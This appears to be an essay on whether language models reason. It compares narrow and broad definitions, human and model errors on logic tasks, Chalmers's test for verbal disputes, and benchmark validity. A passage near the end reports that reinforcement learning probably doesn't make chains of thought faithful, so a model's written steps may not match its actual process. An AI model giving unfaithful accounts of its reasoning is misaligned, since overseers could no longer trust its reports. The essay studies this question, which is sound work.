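Mental models fit the narrow definition better than they first appear to, because a complete search for counterexamples is an exact test of validity, and Lawrence and Maasch's notion of a rule is broad enough to include such a search. If Johnson-Laird is right, people fall short of the definition mainly because they stop searching too soon.

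Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose, in their argumentative theory, that reasoning evolved for producing reasons that persuade other people and evaluating the reasons others give. In their view, favouring your own side is useful when you are making a case, since your opponents will look for the flaws. The theory fits the finding that groups who discuss the selection task do much better than people working alone. It is harder to reconcile with the narrow definition, because Mercier and Sperber think we recognise a good reason by intuition rather than by working through formal steps.

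Dual-process theories distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and allow that the slow kind can follow explicit rules. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* describes this as the usual framework for explaining belief bias. On this account, a believable conclusion leads people to quickly judge an argument valid, and deliberate thought sometimes overrides that judgment. If this account is right, people meet the narrow definition some of the time.

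However, slow thinking doesn't guarantee that someone finds the right rule. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found that the slowest 15 per cent of their participants, who spent more than 80 seconds on the selection task, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. Fast thinking can also look rule-governed. In the experiment that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, people seemed to apply modus ponens to words they had not consciously seen.

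### Slips, corrections and paper

Defenders of the narrow definition can reply that people have the right rules but slip when applying them. A tired accountant who adds a column wrongly still knows how to add. This explains errors that come and go, but many human errors persist. Studdiford and Lupyan asked 142 people simple questions about everyday situations, and 71 per cent of the answers were correct. People in a second group then got another try at the questions they had answered wrongly. The researchers estimated that a wrong first answer made a wrong second answer almost four times as likely, and people would even justify their mistakes.

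Some of these mistakes may come from sensible readings of a very short story. In one question, a drink or dish is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and participants choose whether the drink or dish gets warmer or colder. When it was coffee, 79 per cent correctly chose "colder", but when it was stew, fewer than 1 per cent did. A reader might well assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew.

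Language models also make both kinds of error. When Pushkin and Abbé tested o4-mini, most of its mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi were scattered slips, while some of its mistakes in checker jumping recurred more often than not. If we excuse scattered slips in people, we have to excuse them in models too, and recurring errors count against both.

Another reply is that people can recognise a rule and correct themselves by it. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that we can step back from a quick answer and see that it was wrong. But people don't always do this. Bruckmaier and colleagues report that Wason had some participants turn over the 7. They found an A, which broke the rule, yet still claimed that choosing the card was unnecessary. Current reasoning models also recheck their work, with similarly mixed results, though it is hard to tell whether they treat their own rule as the standard, which Broome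 requires.

The last reply is that someone who knows long division can divide numbers of any length, given enough time and paper. Small errors add up for people as they do for models, but a careful person can check each line. A language model can use its chain of thought as paper, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with enough written steps can carry out any ordinary algorithm. But the models tested in RELIC stopped following long procedures and began to guess. A person asked to apply 500 grammar rules by hand might do the same. A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, though software that saves its notes can extend this, much as a person can fetch more paper.

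Given these replies, defenders of the narrow definition can allow for slips, in which case a model's occasional mistakes count against it no more than a person's do. Otherwise, they must require exactness every time and accept that people reason much less often than we thought. The first option is more plausible, because under the second, an accountant who makes one mistake in a long calculation would not have been reasoning by the rules of arithmetic.

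That supports claim 4, but claim 4 only removes an objection. A faulty calculator also makes mistakes, and that isn't evidence that it reasons. We would learn more from the comparison with people if models made the same mistakes for the same reasons.

### People and models on the same problems

Lampinen and colleagues compared people with models of the time, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both were more likely to accept an argument when its conclusion was believable, and both generally did better on the selection task when the rule was realistic. But they made different errors on that task. People tended to choose the two cards the rule mentioned. The larger models were right more often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely than people to pick a card for which the "if" part of the rule was false. Such a card can't break the rule.

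Belief bias has since nearly disappeared in the stronger models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared accuracy when logic agreed with common belief and when it conflicted. In the conflicting cases, accuracy fell from 82 to 35 per cent for the small model Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 99.2 to 98.4 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B.

Content still affects performance on the selection task. Abe and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b solved every problem about an obligation, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", but only 70 per cent of problems with arbitrary rules. Usually, fewer than 10 per cent of people solve the arbitrary version, so the model came much closer than most people to applying the general rule.

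Even where models make the same errors as people, the cause may differ. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a model may copy human mistakes from its training text, or it may rely on familiar content for the same reason people do, because most of what it encounters is believable. To look for the cause, Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the attention components that responded most to a story's details, and the models' answers became less like people's. Switching off the components that responded most to the story's abstract structure had much less effect. This supports their view that models resemble people by matching patterns, though nobody can run the same experiment on people. The strongest models they tested, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, beat people with 90 and 87 per cent correct, and their answers were less like people's.

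*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compares how people and models learn rules. The learner has to work out what makes an object "wudsy" from labelled examples that vary in size, colour and shape. The rule might be "blue or small, but not both". Other rules compare objects, such as "the same colour as another object". Loo and colleagues tested models on 112 such rules from an earlier experiment with people. The table shows accuracy over the last quarter of roughly 75 objects.

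| Learner | Rules about one object | Rules that compare objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

The scores are similar, but GPT-4's rules were often not the intended ones. When asked to state its rule, it gave a correct equivalent for 44 per cent of the single-object rules and none of the comparative ones. For "the same colour as another object", it wrote "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))", which lists features of earlier examples. Its labels for single-object rules matched its stated rules 96 per cent of the time, but it wrote the rule just before labelling and could have read the rule from its own text. People in the earlier experiment described their rules much less precisely than they seemed to apply them.

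Loo and colleagues then trained Gemma on some of the human answers, including the mistakes. On new lists of objects, it accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in people's answers, more than the best earlier model, which builds its rules from logical operators. It failed completely on "the same colour as another object", which people learned well. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) reports that a model combining rules with a neural network also predicts people's answers better than 21 models that use only rules. A model can predict people's answers well without working the way people do, but these results make it less likely that people were only applying logical rules.

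In a study of conditionals, many models followed fixed rules more strictly than people did. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 313 people and 25 models in four languages. In one story, Mary says that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50 euros, and the lawn has not been mowed. People concluded from stories like this more than 88 per cent of the time that Paul didn't get the money. In another, John is not hungry, and Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. People concluded 57 per cent of the time that there was pizza.

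Logic alone supports neither conclusion, because a conditional does not determine what happens when its "if" part is false. People also consider what a speaker would normally mean. Twelve of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, used only the logical meaning and generally drew neither conclusion. Eight others treated every "if" as "if and only if", so they were right about Paul's money but denied that there was pizza. If reasoning only meant applying one rule exactly, both groups of models would have done better than the people who understood Mary.

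## Whether the dispute is only about a word

The blog post *Debating If LLM Reasoning Is "Actually Reasoning" Is Meaningless* (2025) argues that these disagreements depend entirely on what "reasoning" means. It says that "reasoning" in "reasoning LLM" refers only to writing more tokens before the final answer, which improves results, and that "nothing more is promised". It recommends building useful things and studying them rigorously instead of arguing about the word.

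That definition is easy to apply, but it also covers the maze model that wrote a trace for the wrong maze before each answer, because the extra tokens raised its score. Someone who accepted the definition would still want to know how that model would do on larger mazes. Agreeing on a definition can therefore settle the argument about the word without settling other disagreements.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to tell whether a dispute is only about a word. He starts with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing from north of it to east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Once people separate these two meanings, they have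 nothing left to disagree about.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. To test for this, he has the parties stop using the word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If they can find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal. Otherwise it almost certainly was, unless the word is so basic that the language has no other way to express its meaning, as may be true of "good".

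### Banning the word "reasoning"

Some disputes about reasoning seem to disappear under this test. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a kind of search in which the results so far determine both the next step and when to stop. Lawrence and Maasch deny that reasoning is search. They quote Herbert Simon's example of a program that starts from axioms and keeps adding whatever follows from them until it reaches the target theorem. Simon says the program is clearly both searching and reasoning. If we ban both words, it is hard to find anything about this program that the two groups of researchers would disagree about.

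For language models, we should also ban related words such as "inference" and "thinking". Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with a separate term for each meaning. Here we can use "exact rule-following" for the narrow definition and "reliable problem-solving" for the broad one. In these terms, Rothschild has little to disagree about with Lawrence and Maasch. Rothschild claims only that the models are problem-solvers, and Lawrence and Maasch take no position on whether today's models follow rules exactly.

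Chalmers points out that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another. Bubeck and Kambhampati still disagree after the ban, because at least four questions remain:

- Does a model's accuracy hold up as problems get longer?
- Does it hold up when conditions change?
- Do the steps inside the network respond to the structure of the problem?
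- Can we rely on the model's written explanation?

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not".

Bubeck thinks OpenAI's newer models have overcome the trouble Apple found with longer problems, while Kambhampati doubts that most models have learned the algorithm. They probably disagree about what would happen on a long enough puzzle, though neither has said how long that would be.

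They should also expect different results when conditions change. If models retrieve approximately, their accuracy should fall as problems become less like the training text. If they reason as people do, they should adapt about as well as people. Melanie Mitchell describes a test of this in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She and Martha Lewis took problems such as what "pqrs" should change to if "abc" changes to "abd", and gave people and GPT models versions with a reordered alphabet or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, while the models did substantially worse. Those models are now old, so we can't use the result to decide who is right about current ones.

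The two researchers disagree most about the steps inside the network. They could agree that a model would pass every test of length and changed conditions and still disagree about how it passed. They might also use "structure" differently, and then Chalmers would have us ban that word too. We could ask instead whether changing a 3 to an 8 inside the network produces the new answer that arithmetic requires, as it usually did when McCoy and colleagues tried it.

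Researchers disagree less about models' written explanations than Bubeck's and Kambhampati's remarks suggest. Bubeck invites people to read the chain of thought, while Kambhampati compares it to mumbling. But Pavel Izmailov, an Anthropic researcher who was on the company's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage faithful chains of thought. So a researcher who builds these models can share the critics' doubts about these explanations. The remaining dispute is mainly about how far the strongest models' explanations can be trusted.

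The dispute between Bubeck and Kambhampati is therefore partly about the word "reasoning". Chalmers would say that if someone still asked what reasoning really is after all four questions were answered, the only thing left to find out would be how people use the word.

### Six systems under both definitions

The table shows that something can meet the "narrow" definition without meeting the "broad" one, despite what the names suggest. The table counts only rules that operate on statements about the problem, which excludes the trivial sense in which any computer program follows a rule.

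| System | Does it apply a rule exactly at every step? | Does it reliably solve novel problems? |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checker such as Lean's kernel | Yes | Only problems of one kind, whether a given proof is valid |
| A program that picks rules of logic at random | Yes | No, because with many rules to pick from it seldom reaches the answer |
| Block's table of conversations | No, it only matches whole sentences | No, because every answer is already stored |
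| AlphaFold | Apparently not | Yes, about proteins |
| A child who makes one slip in a long division | No, unless we allow for slips | Yes, if the child usually gets such problems right |
| A current language model | Unknown | Yes in mathematics, less clearly elsewhere |

The random rule-picker meets only the narrow definition and AlphaFold meets only the broad one, so neither definition contains the other. The table classifies AlphaFold this way because Mitchell describes it as relying on statistical associations. If researchers found exact rules inside it, we would need another example, but the definitions would still differ because the broad one does not require rules.

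The child's case shows that the definitions treat a single error differently. Suppose she divides 952 by 7. She correctly finds that 7 goes into 9 once with 2 left over, and into 25 three times, but she writes that 5 is left over instead of 4. She then divides 52 by 7 instead of 42, so her final answer is 137 remainder 3 instead of 136. Only one step breaks the rule. The last step applies the rule correctly to a wrong number, so it is process-valid but unsound. Lawrence and Maasch's strict standard excludes her whole calculation, while one wrong answer matters little on the broad definition.

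### What each definition demands of a test

A test has **construct validity** if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology and is separate from logical validity and process validity. Quanta Magazine reports an example from Mitchell in which an AI system did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but could also answer them without seeing the diagrams, because the wording of the questions was associated with the right answers. Its score was therefore poor evidence that it could understand diagrams.

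Many tests of language models have weak construct validity, meaning that they may not measure what they claim to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Of these benchmarks, 18.5 per cent tested reasoning. About 78 per cent of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

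Under the broad definition, a good test needs novel problems that represent the whole range the tester wants to draw conclusions about. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME. Contestants can't use calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

Testers also need to say how novel the problems are. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three problems of a certain kind with one that has seen 10,000. The next problem of that kind may require several steps of thought from the first model but only something like muscle memory from the second. If its numbers are new, the problem is novel to both models, but only in the weakest sense.

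Under the narrow definition, the tester has to look inside the system or design experiments that rule out other ways of getting the answers. Mitchell takes an example of such experiments from research on babies. In a 2007 study, babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill while a second puppet helped it and a third pushed it down. Almost all of the babies then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred helpful behaviour.

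In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. When they made it bounce in both kinds of scene, the babies chose each puppet about half the time. The original team disputed this result, but in 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says this kind of exchange is rare in AI research, where most papers report only accuracy.

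Testers can also grade a model's written steps, as Nwadike and colleagues recommend, but if another model does the grading, a correct final answer may distort its judgement. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) used probes to track the internal states of reasoning models as they judged solutions. When invalid steps led to the right answer, the models' internal signs that the steps were invalid tended to give way to signs that they were valid. Testers might get better judgements by hiding the final answer from the grader.

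Lawrence and Maasch provide a 23-item checklist for research on AI reasoning. They say researchers should define reasoning in a way that can be measured in their own field, and state where the system's rules come from. Researchers should also state whether exact application of a rule provably produces each new belief, or offer a hypothesis if they have no proof. They should justify the construct validity of their tests and measure the quality of the process as well as the output. They should also state whether the system's written steps are guaranteed to match what happens inside it, and avoid misleading claims, especially in titles and marketing.

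OpenAI's announcement about Erdős's conjecture would do well on the items about output but badly on those about process, because outsiders could check the proof but not how the model found it.

The checklist isn't neutral between the two definitions. Lawrence and Maasch say that researchers need not all adopt the same definition, but the first item on their checklist requires researchers to treat reasoning as a process. A supporter of the broad definition would reject that item but could still accept the advice to define reasoning before measuring it and to justify the test.

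### Trusting results and trusting the process

Which definition of reasoning we should use depends partly on what we want to do with a model's answers. Mitchell told Quanta that people need "the right answer for the right reason" to trust these systems. Bubeck said "we're trying to be useful", and that talking about what models can do is more productive than talking about how they do it. Mitchell accepts that the importance of the process varies, and gives AlphaFold as an example.

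Bubeck's view is most persuasive when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If a model gives two factors of a 300-digit number, we can multiply them to check the answer, and it makes no difference how the model found them. The same is true of a proof that Lean can check, if someone has stated the theorem correctly.

Mitchell's view is more persuasive when people have to act on an answer before they can check it. Suppose a program reads chest X-rays and is right 95 per cent of the time at the hospital that tested it. That hospital uses a portable machine for its sickest patients, and the program has learned to recognise images from that machine. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, it would classify nearly every patient as seriously ill. A larger test at the first hospital would not reveal this problem, but finding out what the program responds to would.

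The process also matters more when nobody agrees on the right answer. Lawrence and Maasch point out that tests of output are especially weak in moral reasoning, where there may be no single correct answer. If a program recommends prison sentences, we may be unable to say which are correct, but we can still ask whether it applied the same rule to two people who committed the same crime.

Users don't always need to know how a model reached an answer to trust it, even when they can't check that answer. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen its effects in many patients. Good results on past cases can likewise justify trusting a model on new cases that resemble them.

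Researchers who want to improve the models have another reason to care about the process. Pradeep Dasigi, who helped train reasoning models at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Quanta that "we may be leaving some opportunities unexplored". If researchers are wrong to assume that the written steps help because of their meaning, they may miss better ways to get accurate answers.

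### What to call the models

Chalmers accepts that arguments about words sometimes matter, for example when a contract depends on a word or when a word affects how people treat something. The word "reasoning" can affect how people treat a model. We expect a person who reasons to be able to explain an answer and to notice when the usual method doesn't apply, and someone who hears that a model reasons may expect the same of it.

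In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) warned about this problem. He criticised "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers hope a program will do. In a passage that Quanta quotes, he says that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is assuming what he needs to show. McDermott says the researcher should call it G0034 instead, and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. This is much like Chalmers's ban, applied to the names inside a program. According to Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott admitted that he had made these mistakes himself.

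In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe a newer version of the problem, which they call "glosslighting". The term means using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, so that people think of its ordinary meaning but the speaker can retreat to the technical one if challenged. The speaker need not intend to deceive anyone. One of their examples is Wei and colleagues' paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning but has "Elicits Reasoning" in its title.

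Lawrence and Maasch recommend that researchers and marketers use "reasoning" only for processes that are process-valid, which is the narrow definition. This restriction would exclude very little unless people also agreed on which rules count. It would be simpler for writers to say which meaning they intend. "This model solves 80 per cent of new problems of this kind" and "this model applies this rule exactly" are both clearer than "this model reasons", and they require different evidence.

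McDermott was writing about programs that could do little of what their names suggested, whereas today's reasoning models can solve problems that expert mathematicians had been unable to solve. Pavlus compares "reasoning" to "horsepower", a word we use for cars without believing that they contain horses. A car's horsepower helps us predict how it will perform on a hill. We can treat "reasoning model" as a similar claim about performance, as long as we don't infer from the name that the written steps explain the answer.
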